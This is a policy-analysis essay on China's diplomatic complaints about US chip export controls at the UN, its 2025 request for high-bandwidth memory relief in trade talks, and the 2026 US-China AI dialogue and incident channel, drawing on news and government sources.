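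China benefited from accepting milder wording. The General Assembly cannot order the United States to license chips, so harsher wording would have lost votes without getting China any chips. The 2021 resolution complained openly of undue restrictions on exports, and 53 states voted against it. With the milder text, China could show that the whole membership, including its main rival, the United States, had followed its lead on AI. China also got the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties of developing countries.

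China conceded very little, since it could still use the strong language in its own speeches. The vague phrases were also useful because diplomats could later argue for the meaning they wanted.

The United States made a similar calculation. Voting against helping poor countries with AI would have looked bad, and the resolution did not require the United States to change any policy. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, said that the text "was negotiated so it would further the vision and approach" of the American resolution, according to an Associated Press report reposted on kbin.life. Both governments could thus present the resolution as a success for their own policy. Bloomberg called it "largely symbolic", which seems right.

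### What Fu Cong objected to

After the adoption, Fu Cong, by then China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and told reporters that China looked forward to "intensifying our cooperation" with it on AI. He then criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," he said, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, an Associated Press report. He said that the United States should lift them and that they did not foster an inclusive business environment.

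Within hours of the resolution's adoption, Fu applied its vague phrase about the business environment to a particular American measure.

The "sanctions" Fu wanted lifted were the restrictions on where Americans can invest, not the chip export controls, which are separate rules from a different department. He presumably wanted the export controls removed as well, but he was not talking about them. Readers of China Daily could easily think he was, because the newspaper added its own sentence about the export controls of October 2022 just before quoting him.

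### Stronger words in the Security Council

Fu went much further on 21 October 2024, when Switzerland held a Security Council meeting on scientific developments. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2024), he accused "individual countries" of using national security as an excuse to "unscrupulously strangle other countries' high-tech businesses". He said the small yard with a high fence had become a "large yard with Iron Curtain".

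Fu then said that these "man-made divisions" would be "more detrimental to international peace and security" than the risks of technology itself. None of China's other UN statements on AI connects technology denial to safety so closely. Zhang had treated denial as unfair, but Fu presented it as a danger in its own right.

Fu offered little support for the claim that AI is a lesser danger than a divided world. He cited Guterres's warning against a world split into two markets with two sets of rules, but Guterres had also told the Council in 2023 that AI's creators feared catastrophic or existential risks, and he had not ranked one danger below the other. A divided world could well make an AI accident harder to handle, as Xiao argues, but that argument relies on AI being dangerous and doesn't show that it is the lesser danger.

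Fu also argued, more convincingly, that developing countries shut out of technological progress "can easily become weak links in global security", so closing the gap would make everyone safer. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because criminals can use poorly defended networks in one country to attack others. But it is a reason to give poor countries training and equipment, and has little to do with whether China's largest companies can buy the best processors.

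US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the next debate on AI, on 19 December 2024. Washington had announced a major new round of controls, including on high-bandwidth memory, 17 days earlier. Fu told the Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", which he said undermined the right of all countries to use new technologies on an equal footing, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). He added that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide. Even so soon after the new controls, he spoke approvingly of what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima on AI risks and nuclear weapons, the UN Security Council recorded.

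By September 2025, China was making the complaint only in general terms. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that countries should "resolutely oppose unilateralism and protectionism", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The next day he spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum for all member states. He called for protecting all countries' right to develop AI and opposed using AI to maintain hegemony, the ministry reported. Both accounts are ministry summaries, and Ma may have been blunter in person. But China was negotiating trade with the Trump administration at the time and could raise chips there directly, so it had less reason to press the issue publicly at the UN.

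### How a trade grievance becomes a claim for developing countries

Most UN members have no stake in whether a Chinese company can buy Nvidia's best chips, so Chinese diplomats try to make the restrictions matter to them. They describe the target as "other countries" rather than China, and say that every country has a right to develop AI and that developing countries are the furthest from enjoying it. This makes a government that withholds technology appear to wrong the whole developing world, and lets China, which counts itself as a developing country, complain on behalf of the others as well as itself.

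The Initiative's claim draws on the prestige of the right to development but changes its content. The 1986 declaration gives persons and peoples a broad right, whereas the Initiative gives countries a right to one technology. A state could fulfil the older right without having an advanced AI industry. General Assembly resolution 78/311 mentions neither version, which suggests that China either could not get every country to accept the claim or did not think it worth the effort.

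The argument also depends on the doubtful premise that American export controls are what holds poor countries back. The Assembly named the lack of digital connectivity and skills as a "fundamental challenge" for many of them. A country without reliable electricity or trained engineers would gain little if the United States changed its licensing policy towards China.

China is well behind the United States in AI computing power, but it is much closer to the powers that control the technology than to the countries that have none. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), the UN's new scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries.

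American policy briefly strengthened the Chinese argument. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme would have limited sales of AI chips to many developing countries. If Trump had not scrapped it, Chinese diplomats could have pointed to a restriction that applied to the countries they were addressing.

By the same argument, China's use of rare-earth licences as leverage in 2025 also seems to count as disrupting a supply chain through a unilateral coercive measure.

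### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its earlier statements had set out principles, but the plan proposed projects, including shared computing infrastructure, open-source software, common standards, safety testing and help for developing countries. The plan reads more like an offer of cooperation than a list of complaints. Premier Li Qiang was more direct in his opening speech. He named a shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

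Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promoted the idea at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit. Tanner and colleagues report that twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 and that the headquarters will probably be there too. Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for countries to work together on innovation.

The organisation strengthens China's claim to speak for others because it gives China an alternative to the "exclusive groups" it criticises. China can use it to offer membership, training and technology to countries that the American-led groups leave out. If those countries come to rely on Chinese models and computing equipment, Chinese companies will also gain customers outside the reach of American export licensing.

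A body in Shanghai, like the General Assembly, cannot do much about the controls themselves, because the United States alone decides whether Nvidia may ship a chip to China. The body could spread the view that the controls are illegitimate, but that may take many years to affect anything.

The organisation is also somewhat at odds with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The Initiative called for an international institution "within the United Nations framework", where every state would have a say in the design, whereas China proposed this organisation itself and expects to host it. Chinese officials could reply that the organisation supports the UN's work.

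### How developing countries responded

Developing countries have welcomed China's offers of help much more clearly than they have supported its complaint about export restrictions. More than 140 states sponsored the capacity-building resolution, while only 78 voted for the 2021 resolution that criticized export restrictions. The resolutions differ in other ways, and governments tend to join a consensus once the United States has, but the gap is large.

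Neither Brazil's ambassador, speaking in the 2023 debate, nor Guyana's, speaking in December 2024, mentioned export controls. Brazil's ambassador argued that the General Assembly was a better place than the Security Council for a long-term discussion of AI because every state belongs to it, a position China could welcome. Guyana's ambassador praised the American and Chinese resolutions together and looked forward to a global fund that would help small developing states with AI. The South Centre (2024), a Geneva research organisation that belongs to developing countries, described resolution 78/311 as a way to build capacity and make AI ethical, equitable and beneficial to all.

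Russia took up the complaint most openly. In the same December debate, its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, quoted the American resolution's phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment, then noted that the United States had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies eight days earlier. But Russia was objecting to sanctions against itself, and it is hardly typical of the countries China wants to represent.

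Before the first session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. China's emphasis on development therefore suits its audience of diplomats well. However, the ranking doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, and a government that wants training and data centres may have no view on the US chip controls.

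Chinese institutions also offered to cooperate on safety that week. At a neighbouring UN summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models.

Many governments are avoiding a choice between China and the United States. Kazakhstan sponsored China's resolutions of 2021 and 2024, but in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined at the same time, bringing the group to 24 signatories, slightly fewer than China's new organisation has. These governments evidently did not think the chip controls ruled out working with the United States.

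### The American answer

American diplomats have mostly avoided arguing about chips in these debates. Under Biden, they instead competed with China for the same audience by sponsoring their own resolution, joining China's and stressing what AI could do for development. Blinken told the Council in December 2024 that AI could help achieve 80% of the UN's development goals, according to the United Nations. Avoiding the argument denied China a dispute that would have drawn more press coverage to its complaint, but it also left the complaint unanswered before the countries China hoped to persuade.

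The United States could reasonably have answered that its strictest controls apply to a small number of countries and cover chips with obvious military uses, and that most developing countries can buy the computing power they can afford. This answer became more convincing after the worldwide licensing scheme ended.

The Trump administration took a different line. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, members disagreed in the September 2025 debate over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised control by international bodies outright. At the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, represented the United States and talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The administration repeated its rejection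 of global AI governance that September. Washington was putting more effort into Pax Silica, where it could choose its partners. That may be sensible, but it makes it easier for China to present itself as the power that takes the UN seriously.

### Protests without conditions

Nearly all of these statements are protests for the record, which is grade 1 on the scale of linkage. Zhang's 2023 speech and the Initiative are grade 1 because China objected to technology denial but did not ask for talks about it or make its safety proposals conditional. Fu's criticism in December 2024 is also grade 1. Ma's remarks of September 2025 barely qualify, because "unilateralism and protectionism" could refer to almost any American trade policy. Resolution 78/311 does not reach grade 1, because it contains no protest that the United States had to recognise as one.

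Fu's press remarks of July 2024 are a little harder to grade, but they fit Grade 1 best. He went beyond objecting to the investment rule and asked for it to be withdrawn. But he did not propose discussing it or say what China would do if it stayed, and he offered more cooperation on AI in the same conversation.

Fu's speech of October 2024 comes closest to grade 2, a request to discuss the controls. He said that technology denial threatens peace more than AI does, which, if true, would be a reason to discuss it in any serious talks about AI risk, but he did not ask for that. His harsh words did not signal that Beijing was about to withhold cooperation on safety, since Xi agreed to the nuclear statement with Biden in Lima less than four weeks later.

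## The 2025 request for memory chips in the trade talks

On 10 August 2025, the Financial Times reported that China wanted the United States to ease its export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, as part of a trade deal. This is the most specific Chinese request on record. Chinese diplomats at the UN usually objected to technology denial without mentioning chips. China did not make the request in talks on AI risk, because the two governments held none that year.

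### How well sourced the story is

The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to a Reuters summary in the Deccan Herald, Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the US to ease export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips, and hoped for a deal before a possible summit between Trump and Xi.

Chinese negotiators had reportedly also raised the subject with the US government. Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the Chinese team in three rounds of trade talks with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. They met in Geneva in May, London in June and Stockholm in late July, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025). Summaries of the story differ on how hard He's team pushed. RBC-Ukraine's *China seeks to ease US export controls on AI chips* (2025) says the Chinese raised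 high-bandwidth memory "repeatedly" and calls it a central topic. Republic World's *China Seeks US AI-Chip Export Control Relaxation Amid Trade Deal Negotiations* makes the weaker, safer claim that they raised it in only some of the rounds, apparently based on one person's account.

The White House, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the story. The Chinese embassy in Washington called export controls an "abuse" that violates the rights of Chinese companies, RBC-Ukraine reported, but China often makes this protest, so it doesn't confirm the request. No official on either side is known to have confirmed it since. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) treated the request as fact a month after the story in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They gave no source, so they may have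 been relying on the Financial Times.

The story is probably true, because it fits what Chinese chipmakers needed and neither government is known to have denied it. But at least one of the newspaper's sources opposed granting the request. People who feared that Trump would agree to it had a reason to leak it, and perhaps to exaggerate how hard China had pushed.

### Why memory mattered more than processors

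HBM matters especially when a language model writes an answer, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's billions of numbers from memory. Thousands of tiny wires carry the data from the HBM stack to the processor. CSIS cites an estimate by Patel that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. The December 2024 controls also cover the Korean companies, because those companies use American chipmaking equipment. Chinese customers can still buy an older generation, HBM2, but not for use in AI chips.

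Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Each chip has two main parts, the processor and the memory. By 2025 Huawei had enough processors, according to Patel and colleagues. It had obtained more than 2.9 million from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of US export controls, and its Chinese supplier, SMIC, was rapidly expanding production.

Memory was the scarcer part. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the date companies had to comply. The whole stock was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, at about eight stacks each. The researchers expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to be able to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

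Their forecasts show how much relief could have been worth:

| Scenario | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei's expected output in 2025 | 805,000 |
| 2026, with Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 |
| 2026, with enough HBM for every processor | More than 5 million |

The last figure is an upper limit. Five million chips would need about 40 million stacks, three times as many as China had stockpiled. Huawei might not have found that many for sale. Demand was so high that memory companies were already moving production from ordinary memory to HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Patel and colleagues also argue strongly against relief, so they had no reason to understate its effects.

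Later figures support the main point, though. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, far more than the number forecast from Chinese HBM alone. But half of these will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the others will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 will have Chinese HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. Huawei got around the shortage by accepting a worse product, since the version with slower memory has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Epoch AI still considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's output, and estimates that output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power.

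According to RBC-Ukraine, Beijing was much more worried about HBM than about the H20, the Nvidia processor that Washington had just agreed to license. This makes sense if China's priority was to build its own industry. An Nvidia processor helps the Chinese company that buys it but takes a sale away from Huawei, while imported memory lets Huawei finish its own chips. China would still depend on foreign suppliers, but only for memory, and only until CXMT could replace them.

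Patel and colleagues think it significant that Beijing asked for memory chips, apparently the part it was shortest of, rather than for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They add that China also wanted looser controls on the tools for making HBM, a detail missing from the press summaries.

### The objection that relief would be a gift

Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) cites an insider who told the Financial Times that easing the HBM controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". Biden administration officials had reportedly considered the HBM control the most effective barrier to large-scale production of AI chips in China.

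The objection is strong because the usual case for selling chips to China doesn't apply to HBM. Supporters of Nvidia's sales argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but HBM would go into the chips of Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia and its American rival AMD to face almost no competition in China once the stockpiles ran out. Easing the limits on HBM would therefore have hurt the American companies that lobby hardest for looser controls, and mostly helped the memory manufacturers.

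The HBM control is meant to delay China, and two or three years is a long time in AI. That is a reason to keep the control even if its effect shrinks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. An American negotiator could argue from this forecast that Washington should trade the control away while it is still worth something.

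Lifting the ban on HBM, even temporarily, would also have been hard to reverse. If Samsung could ship 7 million stacks in a month, Chinese buyers could have bought several years' supply during even a short suspension. Washington can suspend a tariff for a year and then restore it with much the same effect, but restoring the HBM ban would not recover the stacks China had already bought.

### From Stockholm to Busan

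China had a good deal of leverage because it controls most of the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and was licensing exports slowly in the spring of 2025. Fortune (2025) called this a "strong card" just before the London round. Chinese officials were already complaining that the US had undermined the Geneva agreement by issuing new export control guidelines.

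After the London talks, Washington exchanged chip-design software for rare earths. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed a framework on 26 June that covered both export controls and rare earths, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Lutnick also said the United States had to allow Nvidia sales again to restart Chinese shipments, Patel and colleagues note. Washington was therefore already trading technology for minerals when the HBM story appeared. Experts told the Financial Times that Trump might also use the HBM controls to bargain for a summit with Xi, Semafor reported.

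The joint statement on the Stockholm talks, published in August, dealt with tariffs. The dispute over export controls grew worse on 29 September, when Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. The rule was meant to stop companies such as Huawei from using affiliates to get around the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025).

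On 9 October, China announced broad controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials. A commerce ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the Affiliates Rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Some of the controls covered goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology. Beijing was copying a US method it had long condemned, as the United States claims a similar power over Korean memory made with American machines.

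He Lifeng and Bessent met again in Kuala Lumpur on 25 October. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that China was reluctant to ease the new controls. Five days later, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and their governments announced a deal.

In the central exchange on export controls, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its measures of 9 October, each for a year, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that China would also issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which would amount to removing controls in force since 2023, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The Chinese ministry did not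 mention the general licences and referred to corporate disputes only as "individual cases".

The deal also cut some tariffs and covered soybeans, shipping and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Neither government mentioned HBM. The White House had little reason to announce a concession that would have alarmed Congress, but the Chinese ministry would probably have been glad to announce one, so its silence suggests there was none. HBM was still under export controls that December, when Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the type of HBM inside the H200 remained banned as a separate export, so Chinese companies could buy it only as part of an American processor and not for use in Chinese ones.

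Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi "did discuss chips", according to a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2025). He said the Chinese would talk to Nvidia about buying some, with the US government as "the arbitrator or the referee". Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) reported that he had suggested beforehand that he might raise Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time, but said it had not come up. Trump was talking about finished processors. Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from using the ones Washington had already approved, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025).

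AI safety does not appear in either government's account of the Busan meeting. Xi named AI once, in a list of areas for possible cooperation that also included telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025). The ministry reported no complaint from him about chip controls, although he had complained about technology restrictions at both Woodside and Lima. By the time of the Busan meeting, his negotiators had reached a deal that such a complaint could have put at risk.

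### What rare earths could buy

Rare earths helped China to undo new US restrictions more than old ones, at least until Trump relaxed the rules for the H200. Most of the restrictions that Washington lifted or suspended in the 2025 bargaining were ones that the Trump administration had introduced that year: the ban on chip-design software, the licence requirement for the H20 and the Affiliates Rule. The HBM control, which dated from the Biden administration, survived. The relief on the Affiliates Rule was temporary. The Chinese commerce ministry called the pause an important step and said that the two governments would discuss what should follow it, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

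In the trade talks, Chinese officials reportedly asked for relief on a single component, whereas at the Geneva AI talks they had objected to "restrictions and suppression" in general and, as far as their readout shows, asked for nothing. In return, they could offer magnets that American factories needed immediately. In a meeting on AI risk, China could have offered only promises about its own AI, which Washington might have valued less and could not easily have checked. The trade negotiators were also far more senior than the officials who had met in Geneva.

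But the American position had also changed. The Biden administration had said before the Geneva talks that its controls were non-negotiable, while Trump's officials were openly trading some of theirs. Beijing might have made the same request in AI talks in 2025 if there had been any. The evidence shows that China made the request where it had leverage and a willing counterpart, but not that it had decided to keep chips out of safety talks.

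The HBM request was a serious attempt to bargain for relief from export controls, but it falls outside the scale of linkage. None of the accounts suggests that Chinese officials offered a commitment on AI safety in return or threatened to withhold one. China had minerals to trade, so the request doesn't count as a "chips for safety" proposal.

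## The AI dialogue agreed in 2026, with chip controls left out

In 2025, China reportedly asked American trade negotiators for memory chips. The same negotiators also took charge of AI risk in 2026, but neither government mentioned the chip controls in what it published about the two countries' AI agreement.

### The Beijing summit in May

Trump and Xi opened their summit in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva talks, and agreed to hold official talks on AI again. Xi had complained at Woodside and in Lima about American technology controls, and the MATCH Act gave him a new reason to do so in Beijing. This American bill would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and give the Netherlands and Japan, which also make such equipment, 150 days to align their own. China's commerce ministry publicly attacked the bill in the days before the summit, according to The Next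 Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*.

On 15 May Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told Bloomberg TV that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". He then said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." The two remarks don't quite match, since a minor topic can still come up. The second is firmer, but it covers only export controls and only the meeting itself. Aides may have discussed the controls separately, and the presidents may have talked about sales of particular chips, as Trump said they had in Busan. The Next Web, citing Reuters, notes that the administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to several Chinese companies after the meeting.

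### The New York talks of 20 September

Greer and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York four days before Xi was due at the White House. They discussed setting up a formal dialogue on AI, and Bessent said they had resumed where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026).

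Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began breaking into Chinese computers, a warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Citing Nikkei, Stanciuc adds that the Americans had also planned to raise AI-enabled cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

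Bessent told reporters he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed only that they had covered AI. Xinhua did not mention the American proposal.

Stanciuc reports that Greer said that day that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. It is unclear from this paraphrase who excluded them. The Americans may have refused a Chinese request, or both sides may have agreed beforehand not to discuss the subject.

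Five days later, Greer told CNBC that the chips were "the crown jewels of American technology" and the way to stay ahead in AI, according to Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). He said conversations about them were "not really happening in these negotiations". His reason for the omission was an American one, and he did not suggest that China had lost interest. But "not really happening" is looser than "excluded", so He Lifeng could have raised the controls and Greer declined to discuss them.

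Reuters took Greer to mean a small amount of high-quality American chips that need licences. That resembles the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" argument for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Neither report of Greer's September remarks mentions high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component that China had reportedly asked the US to relax controls on a year earlier.

The negotiators also set up a Board of Trade, which the presidents had discussed in May. The board's role is to negotiate lower tariffs on goods that neither government considers sensitive, such as farm products and medical devices. Advanced chips are among the most sensitive goods, so China can't easily raise the export controls at the board. China's best remaining chance to raise them is at the regular meetings between He and Bessent.

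### Two accounts of the September agreement

Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House published its account of the results in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and would hold the next exchange by November. The word "next" suggests that the White House counted the New York meeting as the first round. The two governments also agreed on a channel for incidents.

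Xinhua's bulletin on the agreement gave the dialogue the same purpose. Bessent had mentioned testing but not benefits, but the White House's text shows that the Americans had also agreed to include benefits. The terms Stan reports do not include model testing, so testing was probably Bessent's own hope for the dialogue.

The new dialogue's stated purpose includes the word "benefits", and Chinese diplomats have argued for years that countries can't enjoy the benefits of AI if others withhold the technology. A Chinese delegate could therefore raise the chip controls under that purpose, and the Americans would have to answer that "benefits" meant something else. At Geneva in 2024, China had needed a vague third agenda item to raise the controls.

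The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), a term researchers usually reserve for future systems far more capable than people. Xinhua's bulletin called it "AI". Beijing may have accepted the American term for joint documents in English and ignored it elsewhere, or the White House may have overstated what China accepted. The name makes little difference to the chip controls, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about other American statements of what both sides agreed, including Greer's statement that they had left the controls out.

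Neither the AI terms that Stan and Berkowitz report from the fact sheet nor Xinhua's bulletin mentions chips or export controls. After the Geneva talks, the Chinese foreign ministry protested American "restrictions and suppression" in its own summary, where Washington had no say over the wording. Beijing could have included a similar protest in a summary of its own in September 2026.

Chinese accounts of the visit stressed harmony instead. Over tea at the White House on 25 September, the presidents agreed to build a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Xi spoke of mutually beneficial results in trade. Xinhua's account of the conversation quoted neither president on AI or chips. Chinese diplomats could still cite "fairness" against the chip controls later, as Fu Cong cited the UN's "non-discriminatory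 business environment" against the American investment rule in 2024.

The White House did not define what counted as an incident under the agreement, and Berkowitz points out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing promised to talk and to open a line of communication, but it did not accept any limit on its own AI.

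### From diplomats to trade negotiators

In Geneva, officials from the State Department and the National Security Council had met the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's America department. The 2026 talks were between US Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trade Representative Greer and a Chinese vice premier. Washington does not seem to have changed its representatives because of AI. In *Scoop*, an Axios report from the week of the talks, Curi and Caputo (2026) quote a senior official who said Bessent and Greer were already "the point guys on China". The planned agenda covered AI, trade and rare earths, and sources told them it would stay flexible.

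This arrangement makes it easier in one respect to link AI safety to chip controls. Nobody at the Geneva talks had the authority to trade a safety commitment for a chip licence, even if both governments had wanted such a deal. He Lifeng and Bessent are senior enough to take one to their presidents, and they handle enough subjects to balance a concession on one against a gain on another.

But putting both subjects before the same negotiators also gives China less reason to offer AI safety commitments in exchange for chips. If He wants looser controls on memory chips, he can offer rare earths, which won concessions in 2025, instead of promises about AI. A trade of chips for minerals is therefore more likely than one of chips for safety.

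The new channel also makes silence about the controls harder to interpret. AI was the only subject in Geneva, so China had to complain about the controls there or not at all, whereas in New York He could have raised them under trade without anyone recording it as part of the AI talks. The Chinese account of the New York talks is ambiguous on whether the two subjects were separate. Reuters' *China, US had 'frank, constructive' talks in New York* (2026) paraphrases it as treating AI as one of the economic and trade matters, while in Sedensky's version the officials discussed AI and also had talks on trade.

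The AI dialogue is at risk because it now depends on the trade truce. Stanciuc reports that the truce was due to end on 10 November, along with China's suspension of its rare-earth controls. Bessent said during Xi's visit that the two sides had extended the truce to 10 January. If it breaks down, the officials responsible for AI incidents will also be imposing tariffs on each other, and the AI talks could stop without either side setting a precondition.

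### The warning against "fear-mongering"

In the week before the New York talks, the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" about AI. Curi and Caputo report that it was responding to American AI companies that had called for slower development. The ministry said all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

This seems odd at first, because China would have gained if only the American companies had slowed down. Trump had rejected a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up, according to Sedensky. But the ministry may have expected any slowdown to bind Chinese companies too, which would have kept them behind. It may also have feared that talk of danger would become an excuse for new restrictions, as Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had warned in May. Either motive would fit earlier Chinese arguments, but the ministry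 is not reported to have mentioned chips.

The warning helps explain why nobody proposed trading access to chips for safety commitments. Such a bargain needs a commitment that Washington wants and that requires a concession from Beijing. Slowing AI development would have qualified, but both governments opposed it. An incident channel requires very little of China and protects China too, so He would have struggled to ask for chips in return.

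### Had Beijing stopped asking?

The consultancy Trivium China concluded from Greer's remarks in May that Beijing no longer saw looser chip controls as a top priority. Its analysts noted in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) that China had itself been restricting imports of American chips. They reasoned that Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips even where these are worse, and that the American controls push them to do so. They therefore expected Chinese officials to tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington did not suddenly make them much tighter.

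Beijing's delays in admitting the H200 strongly support this. However, Trivium China inferred what Beijing wanted from an American official's account of a meeting. Greer's statement would have been equally true if his own side had ruled out the subject in advance. Even if the controls were no longer a top priority, Chinese officials may still have asked about them. Greer had said in 2025 that China always raised them in trade talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*.

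Chinese officials kept objecting to American restrictions in other settings. The commerce ministry attacked the MATCH Act just before the summit. In a call with Bessent around the start of August, He Lifeng's side voiced "serious concern" about new US curbs, according to The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026). Those curbs may not have been on chips. But both complaints were about new or proposed measures, so they are compatible with Trivium's view that Beijing would tolerate existing ones.

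Trivium treats chips as a single good, which is the bigger weakness in its argument. A policy of self-reliance gives China a reason to refuse Nvidia's processors, which compete with Huawei's, but also to want foreign HBM and chipmaking equipment until Chinese companies can make enough of their own.

The alternative explanation is that Washington kept the controls out of the talks. Greer's "crown jewels" remark and his mention of chipmaking equipment on 20 September both suggest this, since he had little need to rule out a subject China had lost interest in. He may, however, simply have been answering a reporter's question. The administration maintained this position after the autumn talks. In November Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access had been curtailed, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip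 exports* (2026).

But an American refusal to discuss chip controls can't fully explain their omission. Before the Geneva talks, American officials had also said that their technology controls were not up for negotiation, and the Chinese delegates protested against them anyway. In 2026, Bessent had even given He an opportunity to raise the controls when he told Curi and Caputo that he wanted to discuss "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". Chinese scholars such as Xiao Qian argue that technology restrictions cause this kind of split. If He raised the controls, Beijing chose not to publicise it.

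The state visit is a plausible reason for that choice. It was Xi's first to the United States in 11 years, and his officials had a trade truce to extend. In Busan, where he also had a trade deal to protect, Xi had made no reported complaint about the controls.

The two readings are therefore compatible. Beijing had probably stopped pressing for American processors, while Washington was unwilling to discuss the memory and equipment that China still needed. The evidence about Beijing is stronger because China actually restricted imports. The claim about Washington rests mostly on Greer's word and on what Chinese chipmakers lack.

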